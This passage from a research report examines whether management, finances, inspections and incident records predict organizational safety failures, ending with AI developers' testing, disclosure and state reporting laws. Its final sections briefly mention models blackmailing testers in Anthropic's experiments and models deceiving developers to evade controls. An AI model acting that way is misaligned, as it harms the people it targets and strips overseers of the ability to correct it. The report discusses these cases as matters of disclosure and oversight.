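Results from other countries are mixed. *How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?*, a survey of Chinese hospitals, reports that hospitals with management scores one standard deviation higher had heart-attack death rates 0.56 percentage points lower, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.11 points. Management scores were not significantly linked to deaths from heart failure or after heart bypass surgery.

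Ward, Phiri and colleagues (2024), in *What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care?*, reviewed 25 studies from around the world. Of the 111 links between management and quality the studies tested, 55 were significantly positive, 55 were not significant and one was significantly negative. If management were unrelated to quality, chance would produce only about three such positive results. For health outcomes such as deaths, 17 of 30 links were positive, compared with seven of 35 for patient satisfaction.

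In studies with a serious risk of bias, 61 percent of the links were positive, compared with 45 percent in studies with a moderate risk. Ward and colleagues also counted a set of related tests as positive if any one of the tests was positive. The true link is therefore probably weaker than the total of 55 suggests, although it is hard to explain away entirely.

### What a single snapshot leaves open

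Of the 25 studies that Ward and colleagues reviewed, 22 were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different hospitals at roughly one time. The main American studies have the same design. Such studies can't show whether good management saves patients or whether rich hospitals can afford both good managers and good equipment. They also can't rule out that good results help a hospital recruit able managers and directors.

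Researchers could learn more by tracking the same hospitals as their practices change. *Strategies to reduce hospital 30-day risk-standardized mortality rates* (Bradley, Sipsma and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 72 hospitals in 2010 and again in 2013, but few of the practices changed significantly, so the study had little change to compare with death rates.

A later project, Leadership Saves Lives, tried to change hospital culture. For two years, researchers worked with groups of staff at ten American hospitals to improve problem-solving and make people feel safer speaking up. *Mitigating structural racism to reduce inequities in sepsis outcomes* reports that the culture changed substantially at six of the hospitals. Their heart-attack death rate fell by 1.07 percentage points, compared with 0.23 points at the other four.

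This is better evidence than a measurement at one point in time because the culture and the death rate changed together. But the culture change was not randomly assigned. The six hospitals may have had more capable leaders or fewer financial problems, which could have improved both culture and care. Ten hospitals are also too few to estimate the size of the difference with much confidence.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

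Ownership changes provide a cleaner test, because they happen on a known date and often for reasons unrelated to safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners to raise profits.

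Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell by 30 percent at the sold reactors and 20 percent at the others, only the extra 10 percentage points would count as an effect of the sale. This removes the effects of nationwide trends and of fixed differences between the two groups.

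Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and malfunctions that disrupted a reactor's power all declined relative to the other plants. The reactors also produced more electricity, which might have given them more opportunities to fail. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A utility with regulated prices could recover many of its costs from customers, but a plant in a competitive market lost its profits whenever it stopped running.

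The improvement Hausman found is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. A lasting improvement in management should not depend on two years of data. Lei and Tsai's correction applies only to shutdowns, but Hausman's other measures also involve rare events and imprecise estimates.

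Neither analysis supports the fear that the sales would make the plants less safe. This weakens the case for inferring poor safety from a stronger profit motive, as Musk did in his testimony about OpenAI. It doesn't refute him, because most of the utilities that sold reactors already had shareholders, so the sales did not turn nonprofits into businesses. Hausman warns that the result depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. Owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and an owner about to close a plant anyway might skip repairs.

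### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit several years later. These buyouts don't reliably make companies less safe, which suggests that pressure from owners doesn't generally make organizations less safe.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in 2017 that workplace injury rates fell significantly after private-equity firms bought companies. They argued that leaving the stock market freed managers from pressure for short-term results, so they could concentrate on running the business well.

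The result was the opposite in nursing homes. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared American nursing homes before and after buyouts, adjusting for changes in which patients they admitted. Private-equity ownership raised short-term deaths among Medicare patients by about 10 percent. The homes also reduced nursing staff and complied less with care standards.

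The most likely explanation for the difference is how much money the owner loses from a failure. Injuries cost a factory owner money through lost production, insurance and higher wages for dangerous work. A nursing home can lose less by giving poor care, because frail patients can't easily judge their care or leave, and the government pays much of the bill. Hausman offers a similar explanation for the nuclear plants, that a shutdown cost the new owners more than it had cost the old ones.

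So we can't tell from investor control alone whether a company's products are becoming more or less safe. For an AI developer, it would be more useful to ask which failures cost the company money. A developer will lose sales if its model often fails customers. An attack on an outside company, like the one on Hugging Face, may cost the developer little unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

### Debt and shortage of cash

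Financial pressure has a more consistent effect than ownership. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records from individual American workplaces to their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6 percent higher than average, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher. Debt predicted later injuries but was not linked to injuries in the same year or earlier, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt.

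Companies with more cash had much lower injury rates, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. Something lasting about the companies, perhaps better managers or safer kinds of work, may explain both the cash and the low injury rates. Most of the hospital studies observed each hospital only once, so they can't rule out a similar explanation.

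To better isolate the effect of cash on injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that suddenly gave some companies more or less cash than others: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at companies that lost it, especially those with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that increasing a company's cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce its injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent.

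Each event affected a different set of companies, so any rival explanation would have to fit all three. Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to arrive and hard to measure. Reason gave nearly the same account of why executives neglect it.

Lenders can also create financial pressure. Many loan contracts include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. If a company breaks one, the lender gains more say in how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety deteriorated when creditors gained control this way, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Stricter financial oversight can therefore make a company less safe.

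These results all concern personal safety, but studies of airlines provide some evidence on technical failure. Rose (1990) compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Dionne and colleagues (1997) also found more serious accidents at airlines with lower operating margins. Debt mattered in that study only for airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite evidence from 2014 that companies with more debt are more likely to recall a product.

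These studies examine the outcomes that matter most here, but they are weaker evidence of cause than the three cash events, because poor managers may cause an airline both to lose money and to maintain its aircraft badly. The evidence also conflicts, since Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw respond that the study was small and did not compare each workplace with itself over time, and that companies can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

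### Earnings forecasts and booming demand

A company can have enough money and still be under pressure to show results. Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and a company's share price may fall if it misses the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or only just beat forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. A company that barely meets a forecast is more likely to have cut costs to do so.

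About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that barely met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company just met its forecast. Workloads were also higher, and companies made unusual cuts to spending that was easy to postpone. These findings support the idea that financial pressure affected working conditions, though managers willing to cut costs to satisfy investors may also neglect safety for other reasons.

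In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. These companies were also more likely to invest in safety and to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Analysts may make companies safer by watching them, but the targets they set may also reduce safety when managers strain to meet them.

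Strong demand creates a different pressure, because stopping work for training or repairs costs more when output is worth more. It also brings in cash that a company could spend on safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects at American metal mines. They used about three decades of world prices for 16 metals, which change for reasons largely unrelated to safety at any one mine.

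When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 percent, the mine became more profitable, but injuries and illnesses per worker rose by about 1.5 percent. Inspectors also found about 1.3 percent more safety violations, including some they blamed on negligence or deliberate acts.

Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. A rise in the price of one of those other metals gave the parent more cash without making it more costly to stop work at the mine being studied. The injury rate at that mine fell, so extra cash improved safety when it came without added pressure to keep producing.

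This supports the view that governance lapses and technical faults share a common cause, but it also shows that haste and a lack of money don't always go together. A developer with billions of dollars from investors can pay for more testing and still have a strong reason not to wait for the results. Its funding alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully it tests its models.

### Differences between organizations and changes within them

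The table lists the main results from both research designs. The results are measured on different scales, and injury rates are a poor proxy for technical failure rates.

| What differed or changed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparisons between organizations** | | |
| Board has a quality committee | Hospital deaths (combined score) | 6.2, compared with 7.9 without one |
| Board members rate their board as more competent | 13 hospital safety and quality measures | No consistent link |
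| Management score one standard deviation higher (China) | Heart-attack deaths | 0.56 points lower |
| Clinicians have encouragement to solve problems | Heart-attack deaths | 0.84 points lower |
| **Changes over time** | | |
| Utility sells a reactor to an independent producer | Emergency shutdowns | Fewer, but not significant without 2008–2009 |
| Private-equity firm buys a nursing home | Short-term patient deaths | About 10 percent more |
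| Cash flow rises by one standard deviation | Worker injuries | About 8 to 12 percent fewer |
| Company just meets its earnings forecast | Worker injuries | 5 to 15 percent more |
| Price of a mine's metal rises by 10 percent | Worker injuries and illnesses | About 1.5 percent more |

The evidence of a causal effect is strongest for cash, debt and pressure to produce, but most of the effects are modest. Suppose 10 percent of well-funded companies have a serious fault, and a shortage of money raises this risk by about a tenth, as it does for injuries. Then 11 percent of companies short of money would have a serious fault. Learning that a company is short of money should therefore make an outsider only slightly more worried. A much more severe shortage could have a larger effect, as the cuts at Texas City suggest.

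Almost all the evidence on board features comes from comparing organizations with one another. Hospitals whose boards have a quality committee or medical expertise tend to provide better care, but these studies don't show that adding either one to a poor hospital would improve it. The lack of a committee can still help an outsider predict safety if careful hospitals tend to create them. It would no longer help once every hospital had a committee because a regulator or ratings agency expected one.

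An organization's safety record may predict later safety problems better than its finances do. Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found that employers with higher injury rates before the pandemic had higher rates of workplace COVID-19 infection in 2020, even between sites of the same company. Infection rates had no link to measures of how short of money the employers were. Past injury rates were therefore informative even about a hazard that was new to these employers.

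## Inspections, accreditation and violation records as predictors

An outsider can look up a company's past injuries, debts and board structure without visiting, but inspectors go inside and judge how well a workplace controls its hazards, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Regulators and accrediting bodies have made enough of these judgments for researchers to compare them with what happened afterwards.

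An inspector's findings may predict later failures, and the visit may also prevent some of them by making managers fix problems. These effects are separate, so a careless inspector's report may be useless for predicting failures even if the visit scared managers into making repairs.

### Medical-device plants

The most relevant evidence on prediction comes from American medical device factories, because the outcome measured is a faulty product rather than an injured worker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects these plants every two years. Each inspection results in no action, voluntary action or, for the worst plants, official action. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested whether these results predicted recalls, using 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006.

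Inspection results did predict recalls when the investigator had never inspected the plant before. In those cases, the risk of a later recall was 31 percent lower after a good result than after a poor one, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017). This estimate accounts for each plant's recalls over the previous three years, its number of products and how risky its devices were, so the investigator's judgment added information beyond these factors.

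The inspection result added little predictive information. Investigators gave the worst result about 16 percent of the time, and a rough calculation from the study's figures gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. They gave the best result about 45 percent of the time, and its ratio is about 0.9, so passing an inspection provides little reassurance.

By an investigator's second visit to a plant, inspection results no longer predicted recalls. This suggests that the link on first visits did not arise merely because bad inspections pushed companies to find and recall faulty products they had already sold. A bad inspection should have that effect whoever the investigator is.

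The plants also seemed to get worse. The risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever result the investigator gave. (Only 171 of the inspections were third visits, so the 57 percent figure is less certain.) Siemsen suggests that familiarity lets a plant relax its standards. In The Conversation, Ball puts more weight on investigators becoming complacent as they get to know the plant and its staff. Both may be right, since relaxed standards would lead to more recalls and complacent investigators would give less accurate ratings.

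The study's online appendix rules out some simpler explanations. Returning investigators gave the worst result about as often as new ones, so they had not simply become lenient. The FDA does not appear to have sent familiar investigators to troubled plants, because neither recent recalls nor the previous result predicted whether the same investigator would return. Recall risk rose when the same person made consecutive visits, but it was lower when the original investigator returned after somebody else had inspected the plant. That last finding comes from only 423 visits, but it suggests that knowing a plant well does no harm if another investigator occasionally inspects it.

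Familiarity may also be part of why the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to recognize the danger. An AI developer that has the same outside group test every new model could have this problem too.

### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals must pass an outside review to receive payments from Medicare, the government's insurance program for older people. About three-quarters pay a private accrediting organization, usually the Joint Commission, to do it, and state agencies inspect the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. It used 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, and adjusted for how ill the patients were and for hospital features such as size and location.

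| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, 15 medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, six kinds of surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths, about one for every 250 patients, would have met the usual threshold for significance but not the stricter one that Lam and colleagues set because they were making several comparisons. That difference may be real, but a patient would have learned very little about the chance of surviving at a hospital from its accreditation alone. Patients rated state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher than accredited ones, at 3.4 stars out of five compared with 3.2.

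The study compared two systems of review, and the more expensive one was not clearly better at identifying safer hospitals. Every hospital in the study was inspected in some way, so the result is not evidence that inspections are pointless. The Joint Commission's accreditation was no more informative than its competitors'. Medical death rates were 10.1 percent at hospitals it accredited and 10.3 percent at hospitals accredited by its competitors.

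Pellegrini (2019) objected that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve, and reported that 135 of 170 published analyses, or 79 percent, favored accreditation or certification. This count gives studies of paperwork and studies of deaths equal weight. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* looked at patients' clinical outcomes separately, and found 15 studies that showed a benefit and five that showed none. Results vary by country. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement in safety or effectiveness, and in-hospital deaths may even have risen. Deaths also rose among heart-attack patients, who are all seriously ill, which makes an influx of sicker patients to accredited hospitals a less likely explanation.

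Some of the more encouraging studies measured how fully each hospital met the standards instead of whether it had passed. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that in Denmark, patients at hospitals with high compliance were less likely to die within 30 days than those at hospitals with low compliance, but no less likely to need urgent readmission. A certificate that most hospitals hold doesn't distinguish barely adequate hospitals from excellent ones. The inspectors' detailed scores may do so, but outsiders often see only the certificate.

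### A voluntary safety certificate

Outsiders may learn more from certification when it is voluntary. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary international standard for managing workplace safety. It required companies to have certain procedures but not a low injury rate, so the theory of decoupling gives good reason to expect certification to be a weak predictor of safety.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, their cases fell by a further 20 percent relative to similar uncertified workplaces.

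Only the 20 percent could be an effect of the certificate, and part of it may have other causes. A company may apply for certification around the time it hires a better safety manager or replaces old machines, and the study's method would count the resulting improvements as effects of the certificate.

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015 and listed audits and certification among the measures with limited or insufficient evidence. Viswanathan and colleagues' results improve on that earlier evidence, but they concern everyday injuries and illnesses, not process safety.

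### Inspections assigned by lottery

Regulators tend to inspect dangerous workplaces, so comparing inspected workplaces with the rest doesn't show whether inspections prevent injuries. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces to inspect, which largely solves this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

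A U.S. Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate because the design was not quite a randomized experiment. The researchers did not know exactly which workplaces were on the list the agency had drawn from, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces that the lottery had picked. The review noted, however, that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

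The same researchers later studied a true lottery. OSHA, the federal agency, ran a program for workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, and often chose at random which ones to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, the study covered 13,251 workplaces in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, and for those the estimated reduction was 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, a result this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

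That is less than half the effect in California. The estimate may be too low, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The true effect is probably between these figures, all of which are modest.

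Successful repairs after inspections could hide only a small part of a rating's predictive power, unless they work much better elsewhere than they did in these studies. Repairs can make ratings look like poor predictors by preventing accidents at the plants with the worst ratings. Suppose that plants which fail an inspection would otherwise have twice as many accidents as plants which pass. If the inspection cuts accidents at the failing plants by 9 percent, they will still have 1.82 times as many.

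OSHA chose workplaces for the lottery based on their past injuries, but *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) points out that a bad record does not guarantee that a workplace is among the most hazardous today. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to forecast injuries at the time inspectors would arrive. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented nearly twice as many injuries with the same budget by inspecting the workplaces with the highest forecasts. It could have done slightly better by choosing the workplaces most likely to improve after an inspection, which were not always the most dangerous.

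### Whether misconduct in one area predicts it in another

Inspectors judge a plant on the hazards they came to inspect. Critics of a company often rely on much less direct evidence, such as when they infer from a false statement to investors that its product is unsafe. This inference makes sense if a company's willingness to break rules is general, so that one that breaks accounting rules also breaks safety rules.

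Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, used enforcement records for American public companies from 1994 to 2011 to test whether companies with worse records were more likely to misreport their finances. They ranked each company against others in its industry on product safety, antitrust, treatment of workers and pollution, averaged the ranks over five years, and checked for misreporting the following year.

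A company whose record was one standard deviation worse than average was 12.5 percent more likely to have to restate its accounts, 25 percent more likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and 11 percent more likely to face a class-action lawsuit from investors. These are relative increases in fairly rare events. About 8 in every 1,000 company-years in the sample involved misreporting that led to SEC enforcement, so a 25 percent increase would bring the number to about 10.

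Kedia and colleagues attribute the link partly to culture. If managers care more about finishing a job than about how people do it, employees will cut corners wherever they can. Some of this culture seems to belong to the company and not only to its leader. Among chief executives who had run more than one company in the sample, a company's past violations still predicted misreporting after the researchers accounted for who was in charge. Written values seem to matter less. Kedia and colleagues cite a 1987 analysis of 212 companies' ethical codes that found little or no association between the codes and illegal conduct.

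Financial pressure could produce the same pattern in companies that aren't generally prone to misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019) reports that companies commit financial misconduct and wage theft, such as not paying for overtime, during the same periods. They also seem to commit more wage theft and more worker-safety violations when they risk missing an earnings target. That resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding on injuries at companies that just met forecasts. A company prone to misconduct should commit it in good years as well as bad ones, whereas pressure comes and goes. The five-year averages in *Profiling* suggest a lasting tendency, but some companies are under pressure for five years at a time.

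The measure of violations in *Profiling* is also rough. It includes toxic emissions relative to sales, even when the emissions are legal, and product recalls, which a conscientious company may start voluntarily. Companies with many violations tended to be older, larger and more profitable, and a large company has more sites where inspectors can find violations. The researchers controlled for size, but such controls are rarely perfect. Trouble with one agency may also attract the attention of others. This is less likely for the enforcement cases, because SEC officials told the researchers that they relied mainly on whistleblowers' tips and did not use a database of other agencies' violations.

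Neither study tests whether financial misconduct predicts engineering failures. *Profiling* comes closest because it includes product recalls, but it groups them with three other kinds of violation and uses them to predict bad accounting.

If violation records followed a bell curve, roughly 59% of companies facing SEC enforcement would have a worse-than-average record, compared with about 50% of other companies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. This is only a rough estimate, because many companies had no violations and the real records therefore don't follow a bell curve. The ratio for unsafe products alone could also be higher or lower. Companies probably have some general tendency to behave well or badly, but it is weak, and these results don't support treating a company's dishonesty with investors as strong evidence about its engineering.

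### What the inspectors looked at

The FDA's investigators examined work that could put a fault into a product. According to one inspection report in the appendix to Ball and colleagues' study, a plant had not adequately validated a test it used to screen its products. Another plant had not set up proper procedures for checking that a device's design met its requirements. Hospital surveyors also watch people work, but Lam and colleagues write that they focus largely on the hospital's structure and processes, and less on whether patients do well. This may be why the FDA's ratings were more predictive. The two studies can't confirm that explanation, because Ball and colleagues compare good inspection results with bad ones, while Lam and colleagues compare two kinds of reviewer.

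California requires employers to have an injury-prevention program, which allows a better comparison of a written requirement with workplace practice. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that researchers at RAND, a research institute, found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule took effect. But where inspectors cited an employer for breaking the program's specific requirements, injuries fell by 20 percent, or about one fewer a year at a workplace with 100 employees. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, since inspectors often visit after an unusually bad year. The drop still fits the wider pattern in Dyreborg and colleagues' review, where physical changes that removed a hazard prevented more accidents than training or safety campaigns.

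A weakness of direct observation is that people behave differently when watched. The Joint Commission surveys hospitals unannounced, but staff know when the surveyors have arrived. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) describes a study of 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, in which patients admitted during a survey were less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the three weeks before or after it. The surveyors therefore saw better care than the hospitals normally gave. Records of routine work, such as maintenance logs or past test results, are harder to improve just for an inspection.

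The device-plant study offers little evidence that a rating also depends on the skill of the person giving it. The investigators had on average made more than 20 inspections at other plants, and some had made over 100, but this experience had almost no effect on recall risk or on how well their ratings predicted it. The number of inspections someone has made is a poor measure of skill, so better training might still help. Whether the investigator was new to the plant did make a difference. Ball and colleagues estimated that never sending the same person twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, at an extra cost of $800,000 in travel.

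## Why better-run organizations can report more incidents

Recalls, injuries and leaks enter the records only if somebody notices them and writes them down. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on both how often things go wrong and how complete the records are. Good management should make failures rarer and the records more complete, so overall it could raise or lower the count.

The table uses invented numbers for two plants over a year.

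| | Safer plant | Riskier plant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures that happen | 50 | 100 |
| Failures that staff notice | 40 | 50 |
| Failures that staff write down | 30 | 15 |

The safer plant has half as many failures as the riskier plant but twice as many recorded incidents, because its staff record 60 percent of failures and the riskier plant's staff record only 15 percent. Incident counts make a safer plant look worse whenever its advantage in recording is larger than its advantage in safety. In this example, recording rates differ by a factor of four and failures by a factor of two.

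Differences in how organizations record incidents can reverse the observed correlation between bad governance and bad engineering, whereas random errors in the data would only weaken it.

### Hospitals where staff admit mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from a 1996 study of eight hospital units by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher. She expected units with better leaders and better working relationships to have fewer drug errors but found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and were higher in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a correlation of 0.74.

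The link between better leadership and higher error rates did not weaken after adjusting for how ill patients were. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial." A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. Except for one unit, that ranking closely matched the error rates.

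Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the coaching score, compared with 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in charts. This difference also supports Edmondson's explanation, because willingness to report should matter most for voluntary reports. But eight units are too few to be confident that the two correlations really differ, and even the errors in the charts were no rarer in the better-led units. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Her study is good evidence that well-managed units can have high error counts, but not that those units were safer.

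English hospitals provide a much larger sample, because they all send reports of patient safety incidents to a national system. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) found in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* that hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings. Reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates. Slips and falls made up a smaller share of the reports at hospitals that reported more. Falls are hard to miss, so staff there were probably also recording less obvious problems.

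The national system received about 67,000 reports from these hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in 2013 alone. The hospitals cannot have become that much more dangerous in a decade. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared reporting rates with death rates in 2011 and found almost no correlation (−0.01). Hospitals had more reports if staff said that management encouraged reporting (0.26) and fewer if staff said that management punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). England's hospital regulator was using reporting rates to assess hospitals, which Howell and colleagues advised against.

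However, these correlations are small. Encouragement to report accounts for only about 7 percent of the variance in reporting rates, so a high incident count is weak evidence of an open culture. Outsiders who treated a high count as proof of good management would also often be wrong.

### Injuries missing from company logs

The effect can be much larger where companies have reasons to hide incidents. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied contractors building a large semiconductor factory. They compared the injury logs that federal law requires with the injuries reported to the project's insurance program (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013, *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*). Companies with a poor safety climate failed to report 81 percent of eligible injuries, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one, according to *Why Workers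 Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*.

Out of every 100 injuries, then, a company with a poor climate would log 19 and a company with a good climate 53. The company with the poor climate could have about 2.8 times as many injuries and still log the same number. Studies that take injuries from employers' logs therefore probably underestimate the link between poor climates and injuries. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The review *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* found that estimates of underreporting vary with how researchers measure it.

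Fear is only one reason people don't report incidents. In Moore and colleagues' survey of 135 construction workers, 36 admitted that they had at some point failed to report an injury. Of these, 26 said the injury was small, and nine feared that contractors would not hire them again. Sometimes people don't know how to report. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that failing to report contact with patients' blood or other fluids was 56 percent more common among nurses who knew little or nothing about the procedure. Underreporting was 23 percent less common for each standard deviation of improvement in safety climate.

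Employers can also keep an injury off the log after a worker reports it. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reports a survey of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat injured workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate but would mean the injury did not have to be recorded. One described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until one certified that the injury needed only first aid. Two-thirds said they had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury.

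OSHA inspected companies' injury records between 2009 and 2012 and found violations at close to half of the workplaces, according to Fagan and Hodgson (2017) in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*. They concluded that workplaces with lower reported injury rates were more likely to be leaving injuries out. An unusually low reported injury rate in a hazardous industry can therefore be a reason to look more closely.

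### AI developers that look harder and publish more

AI developers have even more control over their safety records than construction companies do. An injured worker may file an insurance claim, but when a model deceives the people testing it, often only the developer knows. The developer also decides which behaviors to test for, how thoroughly to test and what to report in a system card. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes the failures, as Anthropic did with its blackmail experiments, gives critics more to cite and has a worse record on paper than one that publishes nothing.

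Testing and disclosure vary widely among AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers separately on how thoroughly they assess risks and how much information they share.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | Yes |
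| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | No |
| xAI | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

The three developers with the best grades for testing also have the best grades for disclosure, so they probably account for a large share of publicly disclosed model misbehavior. According to the index, xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. A developer that hasn't run a test has no bad result to disclose. Alibaba Cloud, according to the index, has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency toward misalignment, and a simple tally of admitted faults would count that openness against the company.

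The grades are only a rough guide to how complete each developer's record is. The information-sharing grade also covers other things, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Reviewers relied on public documents and survey answers, so a developer that tests carefully but keeps the results private would probably get a low grade for testing as well as for information sharing.

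Public databases of AI incidents don't solve the problem. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that searches the news for incidents. Both overrepresent harms that are visible to the public and companies that journalists follow closely. A fault that engineers find before release will rarely appear in either unless the developer publishes it.

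Who found each problem may be more informative than how many problems there were. If a developer disclosed most of its known faults before anyone outside had seen them, its testing and reporting probably work reasonably well. If users or outside researchers found nearly all of them, the developer is either missing faults or not disclosing them, which is worrying even when the list is short.

### Reporting and audit laws

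New state laws take some of these decisions away from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers deaths and injuries caused when a developer loses control of a model or when someone steals or tampers with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

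Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident, so developers can still choose whether to disclose much of the misbehavior that appears in system cards. The state will publish only anonymized totals, which outsiders can't use to compare companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for large developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers.

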